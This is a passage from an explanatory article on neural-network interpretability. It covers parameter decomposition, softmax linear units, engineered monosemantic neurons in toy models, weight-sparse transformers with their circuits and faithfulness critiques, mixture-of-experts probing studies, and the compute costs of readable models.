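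The decomposition clearly reproduces only part of the model. With all the learned pieces, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 82% of its original training. With only the necessary pieces, that figure fell to between 8% and 12%, although the prediction error rose only from 2.71 to about 3.0. The last part of training improves a model slowly, so a small rise in error can correspond to a large share of training.

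The pieces also fail the strictest version of their own test, in which an optimizer chooses which supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far this moved the model's predictions from the original's. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence was 0.83, roughly what we would see if the tokens the original model expected had lost a little over half their probability. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions had nothing to do with the original ones. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but some supposedly unnecessary pieces can still affect the output when removed in certain combinations.

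The method also covers attention layers, which is an advantage over MLP neurons. In the model's second layer, one attention head mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers would normally treat that head as the unit. The decomposition instead found a pair of pieces that directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect.

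The new units can also have multiple meanings. In some decompositions, a piece took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its dot product with the input was strongly positive or strongly negative. Gated neurons have the same problem when their two poles are unrelated. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on pieces that are necessary too often, which encourages the method to split such pieces.

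To check how coherent the pieces are, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a piece was necessary and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. When pieces with very low importance were excluded, the results were about as good as for transcoders trained in the usual way. The comparison didn't include neurons, although Goodfire's work on neurons makes that the obvious next test. The model decomposed so far is about 1/120 the size of Llama 3.1 8B, though the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about.

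## Can a network be trained so that its neurons are easy to read?

Researchers can also change how a network is built or trained in the hope of making its neurons easier to interpret. This is easy if the network doesn't have to work well, since a simple linear regression is easy to understand. The difficulty is doing it without making the model much worse or much more expensive.

### Making neurons compete

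In many language models of the time, each MLP neuron applied a function called GeLU to its own sum, whatever the other neurons were doing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GeLU with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

where xᵢ is the sum of neuron i and n is the number of neurons. The fraction, called a softmax, is close to 1 for a neuron whose sum is far above all the others and close to 0 for one whose sum is far below the largest.

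In a layer of four neurons, sums of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged. Sums of (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a feature spread over several neurons loses most of its strength. This difference pushes training toward putting features on single neurons.

By itself, this change made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a network that can't overlap its features can't represent as many. With a normalization step added after SoLU, models at every size up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

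Three members of the team tested readability by judging 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on the text excerpts that activated each neuron most, and counted the neuron as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. The team suggests that larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize.

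The normalization step makes the gain harder to interpret. Suppose a feature spread over four neurons gives them sums of (1, 1, −1, −1). SoLU shrinks these to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06). The normalization then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which restores (1, 1, −1, −1). The rest of the model receives the feature at full strength, but a researcher who looks at the activations before normalization, as the team did, sees only the smaller values.

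Elhage and colleagues therefore warn that SoLU may have hidden some features instead of removing the overlap. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalization than before it. The check was informal and not blinded.

The team later lost confidence in its measure of readability too, because the measure relied on the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. SoLU pushes single features towards large activations, so it could raise the score while leaving the weaker activations as mixed as before.

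### Equal performance with fewer shared neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, asked whether a network needs polysemantic neurons to perform well. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons had to recover the features. Each feature was active in one example out of 64, so about eight were active at a time. To score a neuron, the researchers activated the features one by one and calculated

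r = (largest activation for any one feature) / (sum of the activations for all features)

A neuron that reaches 2 for one feature and 0.5 for each of two others scores 2/3, or about 0.67. A neuron counted as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In networks with 1,024 neurons, changing only this rate greatly changed the number of monosemantic neurons but not the loss. In the network with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. The polysemantic neurons in the other networks were therefore unnecessary, at least for this task.

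The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which filter out interference. If a neuron's own feature adds 1 to its sum, interference from other features adds 0.2, and the bias is −0.3, its activation is 0.7 when only its own feature is present and 0 when there is only interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1, so that no neuron was active, and gradually shrank them towards zero until neurons began to activate and learn. Training then produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before.

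With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss than the others, but with more neurons than features they had a slightly lower one. Wider layers also contained more monosemantic neurons, but every extra neuron adds computation. Removing connections at random to save computation raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better with the same amount of computation.

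Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, roughly one per input number. A second task, calculating absolute values, also needed the biases to change more slowly. The researchers didn't test language models, where they would have no list of features to score the neurons against.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI remove connections during training. After each update, their algorithm keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights, then keeps fewer and fewer, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each stage.

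A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections that the model needs for other things. Zero weights also can't cause interference, whereas an ordinary model has many large weights that never help.

The team trained transformers on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they attached an on/off switch to every node. In this study, a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. They trained the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. Any node switched off stayed fixed at its average activation over the training data.

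At the same overall prediction error, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, which have almost no zero weights. The team mainly measured size by counting connections, which makes part of this difference automatic. If a dense model's circuit contains ten neurons and ten coordinates, all 100 weights from the coordinates to the neurons count, while a sparse model might have only a dozen nonzero weights there. The circuits performed the tasks with the rest of the model held at its average values, and removing them from the intact model severely damaged its performance.

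### How the model closes a quotation

One task is to end a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend. When the string is about to end, the head attends to the opening mark.
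3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the current one. A positive signal raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative signal raises that of a single mark.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes. When the team checked the nodes on all kinds of Python code, only some had exactly one meaning.

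Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over earlier tokens, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. A wrong account of the mechanism probably would not have led to such a specific and correct prediction.

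The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, then interpreted each by hand in about one researcher-day. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes.

### Do the circuits match the model?

In February 2026, Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. This could happen because the search method looks for any small set of nodes that can do the task while the others are held at their averages, and the intact model might normally do the task differently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of averages.

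In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero MLP weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed, without choosing a task. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to identify the tokens where the weight matters, such as "import" and "from" in Python code.

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the prediction error by 0.0010. If restoring it only on the tokens a program picks out brings the increase down to 0.0001, those tokens account for 90% of the effect. The researchers required at least 75%. If restoring it only on the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.0009, they account for 10%, and the researchers allowed at most 25%. They also rejected programs that picked out more than half of all tokens.

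| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, which leaves about 200 of every 10,000 to explain, and roughly 180 of those remain unexplained. The dense model has about 9,850 unexplained weights per 10,000. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the last column's figures for them.

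The programs identify when a weight matters but not what it does, and they can test only nearby tokens. A weight whose importance depends on whether a phrase refers to a person would therefore count as unexplained. Still, the method can add detail to a neuron's description. For example, one neuron in the code model is active mostly on numbers. Some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

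### Using sparse models to explain dense ones

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, the computation sometimes switches from one model to the other partway through, and the final prediction has to match the dense model's.

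In one test, the team gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the sparse signals correspond to something the dense model uses. However, both models had only four layers, and the dense model may calculate the signals differently.

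The 2025 paper *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* takes a related approach, training existing dense models further so that their attention layers use fewer connections. For two tasks in GPT-2, it found that the attention heads and links important after this training overlapped only partly with those important before it, though more than by chance. An explanation of the altered model therefore does not reliably explain the original.

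### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already have a different kind of sparsity. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Developers use this design to save computation, but it may also make neurons easier to read. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found more monosemantic representations in mixture-of-experts models than in dense networks of comparable loss, but only in toy models with artificial data.

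In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained sparse probes, like those Gurnee and colleagues had used on Pythia, to detect 58 concepts in 12 models. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often detected a concept almost as well as a larger group, while in dense models single neurons did much worse. The results were better in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. Size doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since a model that used 1 billion parameters per token did better than a related dense model that used 7 billion.

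However, the method favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Each expert's probes used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Herbst and colleagues also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept. A model with 48 layers of 128 experts has 6,144 neuron groups to choose from, compared with 48 in a dense model of the same depth. If the router sends each token to 6% of the experts, an average expert receives about 300 of the 5,000 tokens collected for a concept, and about 75 of those are for testing. With so many probes and so few test tokens, some high scores could be due to luck. Testing the chosen neurons on new text, including tokens sent to other experts, would show how much of the advantage remains.

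### Can readable models keep up?

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on other calculations. Training also has to calculate updates for the zero weights, because any of them might become nonzero again.

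Gao and colleagues think better software would make these models more efficient, but they don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion. But making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its capability and its readability.

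In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train new models is a downside, but that his team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team suggests building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and looking for the same mechanisms in more capable dense models. It also proposes training bridged sparse models only on important kinds of behaviour, such as deception. Neither approach would require a sparse model to match the best dense ones, but both depend on sparse and dense models working in similar ways.

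SoLU comes much closer to ordinary models on cost, but its clearest gains disappeared at 50 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues have also since found small neuron circuits in a standard model with 8 billion parameters, which makes ordinary neurons a better alternative than they seemed in 2022. A specially trained model would justify its extra cost only if researchers could predict its behaviour better than that of an equally capable ordinary model. None of these studies has made that comparison on a model large enough for everyday use.
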